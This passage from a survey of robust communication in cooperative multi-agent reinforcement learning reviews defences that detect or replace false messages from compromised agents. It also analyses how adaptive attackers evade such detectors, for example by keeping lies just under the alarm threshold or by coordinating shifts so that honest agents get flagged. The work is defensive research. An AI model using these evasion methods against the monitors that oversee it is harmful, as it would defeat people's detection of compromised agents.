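The second experiment was a coverage game like Blumenkamp and Prorok's, with one self-interested agent among the six. The results are the percentage of free cells that the six agents together covered in the first 58 steps, the time an ideal team would need. An honest team covered 71.9% without the filter and 70.4% with it. A self-interested agent trained as a naive attacker reduced the total to 44.5%, about as low as a team with no communication (45.9%), and the filter raised it to 64.9%. Mitchell and colleagues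 attribute the remaining gap to that agent's poor play. An agent trained against the filter reduced the total to 56.5%. It covered 15.1% of the cells itself, compared with 8.3% for an average cooperative agent.

They also tried a much simpler defence in this game, replacing the sum over neighbours with a median. The team covered only 50.9% even when every agent was honest, because a median removes unusual messages and most useful messages in this game are unusual.

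The filter fails when the receiver has nothing to compare a message against. If the correlation in the example were 0 instead of 0.9, a true message and a plausible lie would predict the same distribution, and the neighbour's weight would stay at 0.9 whatever it sent. A sender can therefore lie undetected about any part of the world that only it sees. The filter also ignores earlier steps and the senders' actions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding both, since an agent's actions should be consistent with the observations it reports.

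### Whether the message favours the best action

Checking whether reports agree is an indirect test, because a receiver only needs messages that lead it to act well. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, by Lebin Yu and colleagues, describes ADMAC, a defence that scores messages by their effect on the receiver's choice of action.

For this to work, the influence of a single message has to be separable from the rest. In most systems a neural network mixes all the messages together, and nobody can easily say what one of them contributed. ADMAC uses a policy that adds up separate contributions:

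$$v_i = f_{BP}(h_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_i(m_j)\, f_{MP}(o_i, m_j)$$

The vector $v_i$ has one entry for each possible action. The term $f_{BP}(h_i)$ gives receiver $i$'s preferences based on its hidden state $h_i$, which summarises what it has observed so far. Each message $m_j$ adds a vector of preferences that depends on the message and on the receiver's current observation $o_i$. This vector is scaled by a weight $w_i(m_j)$ between 0 and 1. A softmax then turns the total into action probabilities. Yu and colleagues prove that raising a message's weight always increases the probability of the action the message recommends most strongly and decreases the probability of the action it recommends least strongly.

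In another example with invented numbers, an agent can go north, go south or wait, and its own preferences are (0.5, 0.5, 0). An honest message adds (−0.5, 2, 0) and a corrupted one adds (3, −1, 0). If both messages have full weight, the total is (3, 1.5, 0) and the agent goes north with a probability of 79%. If the honest message has a weight of 0.9 and the corrupted one 0.1, the total is (0.35, 2.2, 0) and the agent goes south with a probability of 79%. The corrupted message still has a small effect because Yu and colleagues chose to weight messages rather than reject them. They did so because a receiver can rarely be sure about a message and a cut-off for rejection would be hard to set.

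The weights come from a classifier called the reliability estimator, whose input is the receiver's hidden state, its observation and one message. Training has three stages:

1. Yu and colleagues train the team without attacks, with every weight set to 1.
2. They let the trained team play and replace some of the messages. Some replacements are random vectors. For others they start from the original message and move it in the direction that most reduces the probability of the best action. The agents work out what they would do with the altered messages but don't carry it out.
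3. They label each message and train the estimator on about 300,000 labelled examples.

The best action is the one the receiver would most probably choose if nobody had altered a message. A message counts as reliable if its preference for this action is higher than its average preference across all actions. In the example, where the best action is to go south, the unaltered message is reliable because its preference for south is 2 and its average is 0.5. The corrupted message is unreliable because its preference for south is −1, which is below its average of about 0.67.

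A random vector that happens to favour the best action therefore counts as reliable, and an uncorrupted message that favours a worse action counts as unreliable. This is sensible if the aim is to protect the team's return, but it makes the estimator less useful for identifying which agent is compromised. The mix of messages in the training data is uncertain because the main text gives a third each for original, random and gradient-made messages, while the appendix settings give half, a quarter and a quarter.

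Yu and colleagues tested ADMAC in three games with five agents each. In Food Collector, agents look for items of their own type and broadcast the coordinates of any other item they find. In their version of Predator Prey, the agents search a 10 × 10 grid for prey that doesn't move. In Treasure Hunt, each agent knows where its own treasure is but can't collect it, so it must direct the others to it. They measured how many steps the team needed to finish. The attacker alters each message with some probability, and the change can be any size.

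The four test attacks differed from those in training. One added Gaussian noise, and another generated ten random messages and sent the most harmful. The other two used gradients, one in a single large step and the other in five smaller steps. The baselines included TarMAC without a defence and a team trained under attack.

The remaining baseline was Ablated Message Ensemble, the main defence that Sun and colleagues proposed. Its policy takes only a small subset of the messages as input at a time. During play, the receiver runs the policy on every subset of that size and takes the action that the policy outputs for most subsets, or the median if actions are continuous.

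Yu and colleagues report that ADMAC performed best overall, but they show the results as curves without a table, so the size of its advantage is hard to state. Training under attack helped against strong attacks but made the team slightly slower without an attack. Ablated Message Ensemble gave some protection but was slow even without an attack, because its majority vote discards information that only one sender has.

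The comparison puts Ablated Message Ensemble at a disadvantage, though, because its guarantee only covers attacks on fewer than half of a receiver's messages, or at most one of the four in a team of five. If the attacker alters each message independently with probability 0.3, it corrupts at least two of the four in about 35% of steps.

In an ablation, Yu and colleagues removed the estimator or replaced it with an ideal one that always gave the correct label. Without an attack, the additive policy did no worse than TarMAC, so splitting up the messages did not visibly hurt performance in these games. The learned estimator made the team considerably more robust, and the ideal one did best. The labels therefore seem to capture what the team needs, and the remaining losses come from the estimator's errors.

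Those errors are most likely where communication is most useful. Suppose an agent has searched one corner and found nothing, and then receives a message placing the target there. Its hidden state contradicts the message, which gives the estimator evidence against it. If the message places the target in a corner the agent has never visited, the estimator has almost nothing to check it against. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a message is hard to judge when it is likely to carry unique information. ADMAC also requires a policy with the additive structure, so an operator can't attach it to an existing CommNet or TarMAC team, and it only handles a fixed list of actions.

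### How far a single message pulls the action

A receiver can also compare the actions that different senders' messages suggest. Sun and colleagues describe such a check in an appendix. They first train a policy that reads one message at a time. During play, the receiver runs it once for each sender $j$ and gets an action $a_j$. The sender's action bias is the distance between that action and the median over all senders:

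$$\beta_j = \big\lVert a_j - \mathrm{median}_k(a_k) \big\rVert_1$$

A sender's bias is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of its suggested movement and those of the median. If four senders' messages suggest movements of (0.8, 0.1), (0.7, 0.2), (0.9, 0) and (0.8, 0.2), and a fifth suggests (−0.6, 0.9), the median of each entry gives (0.8, 0.2). The fifth sender has a bias of 2.1, and the others have biases between 0 and 0.3.

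This check needs no labels, attack examples or model of how agents' views overlap. It also ignores any alteration that leaves the suggested action unchanged. By contrast, the Gaussian-process filter gave the faulty agent very low weights in the picture experiment, although that agent's messages barely affected accuracy.

Sun and colleagues tested it with two compromised agents and six honest ones over twenty episodes. The compromised agents had a clearly larger average bias, but an average over all twenty episodes is little evidence of how often a receiver would judge a single message correctly. The appendix gives no threshold, false-alarm rate or AUC (area under the curve of detections against false alarms), and it includes no test with an attacker who tries to keep the bias small.

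The check was meant to improve Ablated Message Ensemble. A smaller subset of messages makes that defence more robust but gives the receiver less information at each step. In a team of thirty with three corrupted messages, the largest subset that meets Sun and colleagues' condition for continuous actions has five messages. If the receiver first identifies and drops one of the three, the subset can grow to eight. The guarantee for the larger subset depends on the check removing a corrupted message, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it might not.

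The check assumes that honest messages suggest similar actions. When one honest sender has found food and the others have found nothing, its message will probably suggest a different movement from theirs and so have the largest bias. An alarm would then make the receiver discard the most useful message. Corrupted messages must also be in the minority, since otherwise the attacker can move the median. The distance only makes sense for continuous actions such as speeds. With a list of separate actions, a designer would need another measure, such as how few senders suggest the same action.

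### Behaviour over a whole episode

All of these checks judge messages one step at a time. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) instead ranks a team's agents by how suspicious their behaviour was over a whole simulated run. The agents are traffic lights on a grid, each controlling one junction. They run BayesG, an existing communication system in which each agent computes a mask probability for every neighbour and uses it to decide at random whether to take in that neighbour's information.

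BARD-MARL builds a graph of each agent's behaviour. It sorts the observations of all agents into eight clusters of similar traffic situations. Each combination of a cluster and an action is a node, and each arrow from one node to the next is weighted by how often the agent made that step. A traffic light stuck on one phase produces a small graph because it never uses most combinations. The method computes measures of each graph, such as the number of nodes and the variety of transitions, and adds statistics such as the agent's average reward and how often it took its most common action.

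The mask probabilities supply a second kind of evidence. BARD-MARL measures how far each mask probability $q$ lies from 0.2, the value that BayesG's preference for few links sets as a starting point:

$$D(q) = q \ln\frac{q}{0.2} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.8}$$

For agent $i$, Murimi adds up $D$ over all neighbours and averages the sum over the steps of the run to get a single number, $k_i$. A neighbour with $q = 0.2$ contributes nothing, one with $q = 0.5$ contributes 0.22 and one with $q = 0.9$ contributes 1.15. Murimi treats a high $k_i$ as grounds for suspicion.

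An Isolation Forest then scores the agents. This standard method repeatedly splits the data at random points, and an unusual agent tends to end up alone after fewer splits than an ordinary one. The method needs no labels and scores each agent relative to the rest of its team. Murimi tried it on the graph features alone and on the graph and mask features together. A third version, the average score, is the mean of the forest's graph score and $k_i$.

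Results are reported as AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen compromised agent gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Among the best results, the average score reached 0.843 when 10% of 25 lights received inverted queue readings. Graph features alone reached 0.917 when 10% of the 25 lights all held the same phase in a coordinated attack. On a grid of 100 lights with 10% compromised, the forest with both kinds of features reached 0.982 for coordinated attacks and also for lights stuck on a fixed phase.

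These are selected conditions, and the averages over 10%, 20% and 30% compromised agents are much lower. The table gives the AUC for each attack. The last row for each grid is a simple baseline that flags agents with statistically unusual observations.

| Lights | Detector | Inverted readings | Random noise | Fixed phase | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Average score | 0.752 | 0.530 | 0.364 | 0.392 |
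| 25 | Forest, both kinds | 0.636 | 0.488 | 0.592 | 0.607 |
| 25 | Forest, graphs only | 0.589 | 0.541 | 0.584 | 0.602 |
| 25 | Unusual observations | 0.620 | 0.511 | 0.337 | 0.380 |
| 100 | Average score | 0.388 | 0.411 | 0.742 | 0.721 |
| 100 | Forest, both kinds | 0.571 | 0.541 | 0.905 | 0.889 |
| 100 | Forest, graphs only | 0.503 | 0.524 | 0.895 | 0.880 |
| 100 | Unusual observations | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.705 | 0.713 |

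On the small grid, most values are close to chance. On the large grid, the forests do well against attacks that change a light's actions. They do poorly against attacks that change its readings, and the simple baseline beats them there. No single detector would have been the right choice for both grids.

The mask evidence performed worst. Used alone on the large grid, it had an average AUC of 0.340, so compromised agents were usually scored as less suspicious than honest ones. Reversing the score would give 0.660, but a designer would need labelled attacks to know to reverse it, and the method is meant to work without them.

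Murimi also gave the detector the true share of compromised agents, and it flagged exactly that many. This affects the lists of flagged agents but not the AUC, which depends only on the ranking. On the large grid with ten compromised lights in a coordinated attack, the detector's list of ten contained, on average, about eight compromised lights and two honest ones. An operator who didn't know how many agents were compromised would have to choose a threshold, which Murimi leaves to future work.

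Flagging the right agents also doesn't determine how to respond to them. When Murimi cut the communication links to flagged lights, the results failed to meet preset success criteria across all conditions, and the harm was statistically significant in one noise condition.

The larger problem for corrupted messages is that the attacks change what a light observes or does, and none alters a message directly. Inverted readings may still reach the messages, because an agent communicates based on its observations. But a compromised agent of the kind Xue and colleagues study keeps following its original policy while sending false messages. Its graph might look normal while the graphs of the receivers it misleads might not, so BARD-MARL could flag the victims instead. Closer checks on behaviour, such as predicting a teammate's next action or comparing its visible actions with what they should be,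 can at least raise an alarm before the episode ends.

### What each check needs and what it misses

| Check | What it needs | Data for training | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with neighbours | Relative positions, overlapping views, an upper limit on the number of attackers | Honest observations with positions | False reports that fit the neighbours' reports, or about places nobody else sees |
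| Favouring the best action | The receiver's observations and history, an additive policy, a fixed list of actions | Random and gradient-made messages, labelled by the action they favour | False reports that the receiver's own information can't contradict |
| Pull on the action | Honest senders in the majority whose messages suggest similar actions, continuous actions | Honest play, for a policy that reads one message at a time | Small pulls on the action, or any pull once attackers are in the majority |
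| Behaviour over an episode | Records of every agent's observations and actions, mask probabilities, a threshold | No labels; the detector fits itself to the team it judges | False messages from an agent that otherwise behaves normally |

The gaps in these checks overlap when the Overseer falsely reports that the enemy is in the south. The Roaches see too little to contradict it. A reliability estimator could use a Roach's memory of the south, but only if the Roach had been there. The Overseer's message would probably change a Roach's action more than any other message would, whether it was true or false. The Overseer would also fly the same way in either case. Combining the four checks would therefore add little here, although it could help in a game where agents' views overlap.

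Screening messages cannot undo the damage when an attacker also controls an agent's actions, because the damage comes from the action itself. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) concerns actions rather than messages. Its compromised agents replace their own planned actions just before carrying them out. Such an agent could still be identified from a record of its behaviour, as BARD-MARL did with many of the stuck lights on the large grid, but only after it had held up the traffic.

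## What can replace a message that has been rejected?

When a detector flags a message, the receiver still has to choose an action in the same step. It can act without the message, reuse an older one from the same sender, clean the message it received, or predict what an honest sender would have sent. Xue and colleagues chose cleaning, with a reconstructor that reads only the flagged message. Most work on the other options addresses a milder problem, message loss in wireless networks, where the receiver knows which message is missing and can trust the sender's next one. Under attack, a detector has to find the bad message first, and the same sender may keep sending corrupted messages for the rest of the episode.

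### Acting without the message

Some systems can leave a rejected message out. A CommNet receiver can average the remaining messages, and a TarMAC receiver can rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to one. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* uses weights to reduce a suspect message's influence instead of removing it entirely. But many policies take all messages concatenated into one input and need a number in every position, so designers usually replace the rejected message with zeros.

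If a rejected message is replaced with zeros, the receiving agent still takes them as input, and they can be far from the message's usual values. In the Baneling battle, the means of the message entries range from about −3 to −13, so filling an entry with zero would give an expected squared error of between 10 and 170, compared with 1 for filling it with its usual mean.

Zhang, Lin and Zhang (2020), in *Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control*, measured how much worse a team performs when zeros replace lost messages. To get realistic losses, they sent packets between two small computers over Wi-Fi with light, medium or heavy background traffic and fitted a statistical model to the gaps at each traffic level. The three models drop 1.5%, 8.2% and 15.6% of messages on average, often several in a row. They then applied these losses to trained teams on four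 StarCraft maps. Two existing communication systems that received zeros for lost messages won no battles under heavy loss.

Training a system with missing messages helps only if the message loss in training resembles the loss it later faces. Zhang and colleagues trained one system under light message loss. On the map with three Stalkers against five Zealots, it won 60% of battles under light loss and 2% under heavy loss.

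### Reusing an old message

Zhang and colleagues' temporal message control replaces a missing message with the last one that arrived. Each message has one entry per action, and the receiver adds all the messages it holds to its own Q-values. A stored message expires if no new one arrives for a set number of steps (six in the StarCraft tests).

Reuse works only if messages change slowly, so Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for change to the training loss:

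$$\sum_n \sum_{t'=t-w}^{t-1} \beta_{t-t'} \left\lVert m_n^t - m_n^{t'} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $m_n^t$ is agent $n$'s message at step $t$, $w$ is the number of earlier steps compared, and the weights $\beta$ are larger for more recent steps. Senders also save bandwidth by not sending a new message while it is close to the last one they sent.

A small difference between the stored message and the current one can change the receiver's action if two actions have similar Q-values. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the stored message gives Q-values of 2.8, 2.9 and 0.3, so the receiver picks the second action. With the current message, the values would have been 2.9, 2.8 and 0.3, and it would have picked the first. A second training term therefore rewards a wide gap between the two highest Q-values.

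Temporal message control had the best overall win rates under all three loss patterns. On one map under medium loss, when training included the smoothing penalty, 93% of the messages lost within six steps of the last delivery were within a distance of 0.1 of that delivered message. The comparison somewhat favors this method, because it replaced a lost message with a recent one, while the other systems received zeros. Zhang and colleagues did not test the other systems with stored messages, so the results don't separate the effect of reusing messages from that of the new training terms.

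Stored messages need to expire because an old message can become a worse guess than the mean. Suppose a message entry has mean 0 and variance 1, and its correlation with the value $k$ steps earlier is $a^k$. Reusing the old value gives an expected squared error of $2(1-a^k)$, while filling in the mean gives 1. With $a = 0.9$, the error from reuse is 0.2 after one step, 0.94 after six, and 1.04 after seven.

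Reusing the last accepted message works poorly when an agent is compromised. If the attack starts at step 30, the last clean message is from step 29. It soon goes stale, and no clean message will replace it. Reuse also prolongs the effect of any false message that the detector misses. A related approach is also poorly suited to compromised agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) uses a model of the lossy channel to tell damaged messages from intact ones, but an attacker has no reason to make false messages resemble channel damage.

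### Predicting the message

A receiver usually has some evidence about what a sender would say. It has its own history $\tau_i$, the other agents' messages $m_{-j}$ and earlier messages $m^{past}$. The substitute with the lowest expected squared error is the expected message given all of this:

$$\hat m_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\, m_j \mid \tau_i,\ m_{-j},\ m^{past} \,\right]$$

To learn it, a designer can record attack-free play and train a network to output each sender's message from the receiver's information, with the squared error as the loss. This needs no examples of attacks and no labels. If the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each entry, the designer can instead minimise the negative log-likelihood, which for a Gaussian distribution is, up to a constant,

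$$\frac{(m_j - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma$$

The first term penalises errors, especially when the predicted standard deviation is small, and the second stops the network from always predicting a large one. The same network can then flag a message that lies too many standard deviations from $\mu$ and pass $\mu$ to the communication protocol in its place. The policy needs no new inputs.

However, the expected message can be one that no honest sender would transmit. Suppose a sender transmits +1 if the enemy is in the north and −1 if it is in the south, and the receiver considers both equally likely. The best prediction by squared error is 0, and the policy's response to 0 is unpredictable. It would be safer to compute the Q-values for both possible messages and average them. If going the right way is worth 10, going the wrong way 0 and waiting 6, the averages are 5 for either direction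 and 6 for waiting, so the receiver waits.

*Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) introduces a predictor of this kind, called MARO, for lost communication. The agents share raw observations instead of learned messages, and each agent's policy takes the whole team's observations as input. A recurrent network (an LSTM, which keeps a memory of earlier steps) predicts how each observation will change by the next step. It is trained on the negative log-likelihood of the true changes. During play, each agent runs its own copy of the network, fills in missing observations with predictions, and uses the completed set to predict the next step, so errors can build up when observations are missing for many steps.

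Santos and colleagues tested MARO on six small games with four learning algorithms, with three training runs for each combination. At the start of each episode, they drew a probability between 0 and 1 that any given observation would get through. The table gives the average return for four of the combinations (higher is better). IQL and QMIX are algorithms for learning Q-values.

| Game and algorithm | Own observations only | Zeros in gaps | Zeros in gaps, also in training, with flags | Predictions in gaps |
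|---|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee, IQL | −114.5 | −64.0 | −34.1 | −29.6 |
| SpreadXY-4, QMIX | −1132.6 | −1146.4 | −1014.0 | −850.0 |
| SpreadBlindfold, QMIX | −416.1 | −407.3 | −398.3 | −382.3 |
| Level-Based Foraging, QMIX | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

In HearSee, one agent knows where the target is and the other knows where both agents are, so neither has all the information the team needs. The two Spread games also divide this information among the agents. Prediction did best in all three games. MARO matched or beat every alternative in 22 of the 24 combinations.

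The two exceptions were both in Level-Based Foraging, where agents have to cooperate to collect food. MARO did worse there than agents that ignored their teammates' observations. Santos and colleagues attributed this to the policy, which had seen only true observations in training. When they also dropped observations during training and filled the gaps with predictions, the QMIX result rose from 0.44 to 0.60. The change didn't help in every game, but it suggests that a predictor may work poorly when added to a team with frozen policies.

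Santos and colleagues also assume that every observation gets through at the first step, which helps MARO. If an agent is compromised from the start, the predictor begins with false information and has no true observation from that agent to correct it. Santos and colleagues leave learned messages to future work.

*Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (2026) builds on MARO and identifies another weakness in its loss function, which treats all transitions equally, whether or not an error would affect the team's decisions. The squared error used to train Xue and colleagues' reconstructor has the same weakness.

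A receiver could combine prediction, which uses its own information, with cleaning, which uses the corrupted message. If the clean message has variance 1, the receiver's own information predicts it with a mean squared error of 0.36, and the attack adds independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, then cleaning alone leaves an error of at least 0.5. Combining the two can reduce the error to 1/(1/0.36 + 1), or about 0.26. This result holds only if the perturbation is noise of known variance. If the attacker replaces the message entirely, the receiver can use only the prediction.

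### Merging all messages into one estimate

*Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (Yuan, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents CroMAC, which was designed to handle attacks. The receiver treats its own history and every message as partial views of the same underlying state and merges them into one estimate, with no detector and without rejecting any messages.

An encoder turns each message into a Gaussian distribution over a hidden vector. A product of experts then multiplies the distributions together. In the standard form, with a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the merged mean for each entry is

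$$\mu = \frac{\sum_j \mu_j / \sigma_j^2}{1 + \sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

so a view with a small standard deviation $\sigma_j$ counts for more. With invented numbers, two views with means of 1.0 and 1.2 and standard deviations of 0.5 give a merged mean of 0.98. A third view with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 2 lowers it only to 0.87. If that third view has a standard deviation of 0.5, the merged mean drops to −0.25. A confident lie can therefore outweigh two true reports.

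Yuan and colleagues deal with this in CroMAC by assuming that an attacker may alter every message but can change each entry by at most $\epsilon$. During training, a separate network encodes the true state, and the method computes the range of Q-values each action can take when this encoding shifts by a fixed amount. If catching is worth between 3.4 and 4.2 and waiting between 2.9 and 3.3, no shift of that size can change the choice. Training pushes the ranges of different actions apart. It also pulls the merged estimate towards the encoding of the true state by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Because the guarantee is computed on the encoding of the true state, it applies to the actual messages only to the extent that the merged estimate matches that encoding.

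Yuan and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the baselines on several games, including Traffic Junction and two StarCraft maps. A later comparison by another group was much less favourable.

### Redundancy inside a message

*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) protects a message by spreading each fact across all of its entries. Its method, Herm, assigns a random vector of up to about 256 numbers to each concept, such as "enemy 2", "horizontal position" or a particular value. Random vectors of this length are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine between any two of typically about 0.06. An operation called binding joins an attribute to its value, and many such pairs are added together to form one message. A receiver with the same list of vectors can reverse the binding and look up the nearest value on the list. Because every fact depends on all the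 entries, noise in individual entries mostly averages out.

Song and colleagues attacked the messages with a single gradient step in the direction that most changes the receivers' policy. The attack size is a fraction of the typical largest message entry. The table gives success rates in per cent. MAIC-AME combines an existing communication system with Sun and colleagues' Ablated Message Ensemble.

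| Game | System | No attack | Size 0.1 | Size 0.3 | Size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, first version | CroMAC | 99.3 | 16.2 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Hallway, first version | MAIC-AME | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hallway, first version | Herm | 100.0 | 99.0 | 95.5 | 92.7 |
| StarCraft, 5m_large | CroMAC | 16.3 | 10.7 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| StarCraft, 5m_large | MAIC-AME | 48.9 | 44.1 | 26.5 | 15.1 |
| StarCraft, 5m_large | Herm | 67.2 | 58.3 | 31.8 | 18.6 |

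CroMAC's guarantee covers only changes up to the $\epsilon$ chosen in training, and these attacks may well have exceeded that limit, so its collapse in Hallway doesn't contradict the guarantee. Herm held up very well in Hallway, but on the StarCraft map it lost nearly three quarters of its wins under the largest attack. Under a multi-step attack with the same setting, MAIC-AME did slightly better than Herm (36.0 against 33.9).

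This kind of redundancy protects a message from corruption in transit, but not from a compromised sender. A sender that has the list of vectors can encode a false position just as it would a true one, and the encoding will protect the false position from noise too.

*Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) presents MARC, which trains messages to contain information that helps predict the next observations. An extra network makes this prediction from the previous observations and messages, and its squared error is added to the training loss. The paper supports the method with a theorem that messages reduce uncertainty about later observations, but the theorem's inequality also holds, with equality, for a message that contains nothing useful. The experiments are better support, since teams with MARC learned several games faster or to a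 higher level than teams with CommNet or TarMAC.

Pina and colleagues tested robustness to compression, but not to missing or hostile messages. The sender rewrites its ten-number message as a sum of cosine waves and transmits only some of the coefficients, and the receiver rebuilds an approximation. Performance fell as compression increased, but the teams could still learn. The predictor could be useful when messages are missing or hostile, because messages that help forecast the next observations should also help a receiver guess the next message.

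### The limit on checking and replacing

How well can any of these methods do? The receiver's information sets a limit, and the Gaussian case gives it exactly. Let a clean message $m$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $x$ be the receiver's best summary of everything else it knows, scaled the same way. If the two are jointly Gaussian with correlation $r$, the best prediction is $rx$, and its expected squared error is

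$$\mathbb{E}\left[(m - rx)^2\right] = 1 - 2r^2 + r^2 = 1 - r^2$$

The prediction error is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so a detector that flags 1% of honest messages must set its threshold at 2.58 standard deviations from the prediction. Any message closer than that passes. The last column of the table gives the expected squared error if an attacker who knows the prediction always sends a message right at the threshold.

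| Correlation $r$ | Error of the prediction | Largest shift from the prediction that passes | Error from an attack at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.58 | 7.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.23 | 5.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.55 | 2.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

At $r = 0.8$, an attacker can move the message by one and a half times its normal spread without triggering an alarm. At $r = 0.99$, the attacker has little room to do so, and a replacement is almost as good as the original.

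The prediction error is also the value of the message, because a receiver that reads a clean message has no error and one that must predict it has an error of $1-r^2$. A message is therefore easiest to check and replace when the receiver needs it least. This part of the result doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption, because for any distribution the best predictor's error equals the variance that the receiver's information can't explain.

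False alarms make this worse, since they fall on the honest messages that differ most from the prediction. In the Gaussian case, the average squared error of a replacement after a false alarm is about 8.4 times the usual prediction error. Even so, false alarms are rare, and a receiver facing attacks at the threshold does better with the detector than with predictions alone if the attacker is active in fewer than about 12% of steps. This break-even point is the same for every $r$ below 1.

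There are two ways around the limit. First, some of a message's variation may not affect the receiver's action, as with the random noise that NDQ adds to its messages, and predicting that part poorly raises the squared error without lowering the team's return. Second, a detector can average prediction errors over time. If the errors are independent from step to step, the average of nine has a third of the spread of a single error, so at $r = 0.8$ a constant shift would reach the threshold at 0.52 instead of 1.55. An attacker can avoid this by varying the direction of the shift.

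### When only the Overseer can see

On the StarCraft map 1o_2r_vs_4r, the Roaches depend on the Overseer to find the Reapers. Until the Roaches meet the Reapers, $r$ is close to 0 for the part of the message that gives the Reapers' position, so a predictor can only output something like their average position.

The correlation rises later because, after several true messages, a Roach can estimate where the Reapers have moved. A lie that begins halfway through the approach is therefore easier to catch than one told from the first step. Once a Roach sees the Reapers itself, $r$ is close to 1, and it no longer needs the Overseer.

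Xue and colleagues' cleaning filter still reached a win rate of around 55% on this map, probably in part because their attacker altered messages without erasing them, which left something to repair. The random choice of the compromised agent may also have helped, because it fell on the Overseer only one time in three on average. If each of the five runs made a fresh choice, there is a 13% chance that none of them compromised the Overseer. The results don't separate attacks on the Overseer from attacks on the other agents.

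*LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an Overseer to motivate a method in which a large language model designs the messages. The method separates the essential parts of an observation from the redundant ones so that each agent can send what its teammates need to reconstruct the state. Like NDQ's training objective, this saves bandwidth, but the parts that look redundant are the ones a receiver could use to check a message.

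### When several senders overlap

Several senders may see the same thing. Mitchell and colleagues' filter already uses this overlap to check messages, and a predictor could also use it to replace a rejected one. In the formula, $x$ would then summarise the other messages as well, and $r$ would rise.

The gain has a ceiling, however. Suppose that every pair of messages has a correlation of 0.8 and the receiver has no other information. Predicting one message from $k$ others leaves an error of

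$$1 - \frac{0.64\,k}{1 + 0.8\,(k-1)}$$

The error is 0.36 with one other message and 0.25 with four. It stays above 0.2 with any number, because each message contains some variation of its own. The largest shift that passes is 1.55 with one other message and 1.28 with four.

Overlap also lets compromised agents influence the prediction. With five messages, each of the other four has a weight of about 0.24 in predicting the fifth. If two of the five senders shift their messages by the same amount $\delta$, each false message lies about $0.76\,\delta$ from its prediction and each honest one $0.47\,\delta$, so the false messages still have the larger errors. If three senders do this, the distances are $0.53\,\delta$ for a false message and $0.71\,\delta$ for an honest one. The detector is then more likely to flag the honest agents and replace their messages with predictions that include most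 of the false shift. This attack requires the compromised agents to coordinate, which Xue and colleagues assume does not happen.

Other messages cannot replace a rejected one if only its sender had the information. In Hallway, for example, each agent has to time its arrival at a goal with the others, but only it knows its own position. In Song and colleagues' tests, the system with Ablated Message Ensemble, which decides from subsets of the messages, succeeded in only about 5% of episodes in the first version of Hallway and 4% in the second, even without an attack.

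The larger StarCraft map, 1o_3r_vs_4r, has a third Roach and therefore one more sender, but still only one agent that can find the Reapers. Replacing that Roach with a second Overseer would let the other Roaches compare two reports. It would also leave the team with one fewer fighter, and if the reports disagreed, the Roaches would still not know which one to believe.

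## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

The message filter of Xue and colleagues trained against one frozen attacker and met the same attacker in the test. A real attacker could study the filter first and change its messages accordingly. To measure this, an evaluator trains the defence, freezes it and then optimises an attack against it, which is called adaptive evaluation. With $\zeta$ for the frozen defence and $\xi$ for the attacker's policy, the attacker solves

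$$\min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, \xi, \zeta\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward. In practice the optimiser finds some attack, and better ones may exist. A large loss therefore shows that the defence is weak, but a small loss may only mean that the search was poor.

### Retraining the attacker against a frozen filter

Xue and colleagues tested this on CommNet by freezing the trained filter and retraining the attacker while the filter kept working inside the team. The attacker was still rewarded with the negated team reward, so it didn't need to see the detector's output. In Predator Prey, the team's return gradually fell as the attacker trained, by around 30% in the easier version and 20% in the harder one. NDQ's win rate also fell significantly, although they give no figure. They report no such test for TarMAC.

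Without a filter, the first attacker lowered CommNet's return by 40% in the easier version and 33% in the harder one. If the filter had fully restored the return, the retrained attacker did about three quarters and 60% of that damage again, respectively. These shares are rough because the two attackers may have had different amounts of training.

The fall in return doesn't show how the attacker got past the filter. The attacker may have found messages that the detector rarely flags, or it may have sent messages that the detector flags but the reconstructor turns into harmful substitutes. The reconstructor's only input is the flagged message, so whoever controls that message also controls the substitute, within the range of outputs the network can produce. Predicting the message from the receiver's own information would close this second route, but training the detector further would not.

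Mitchell and colleagues had earlier run the same kind of adaptive test by training an omniscient attacker against their Gaussian-process filter, which also failed.

### A detector that compares actions with predictions

*Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) treats the adaptive attacker more formally. The attacker controls one team member's actions, and the other agents try to identify that member. The method does not depend on messages.

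Each agent has one predictor for every teammate. The predictor is a recurrent neural network that takes the agent's own observations so far and outputs a probability for each action its teammate could take next. Kazari and colleagues trained the predictors on 20,000 episodes of attack-free play by a finished team, so they needed no examples of attacks. At each step, the agent scores the action that its teammate actually took and averages the scores over a window of $w$ steps:

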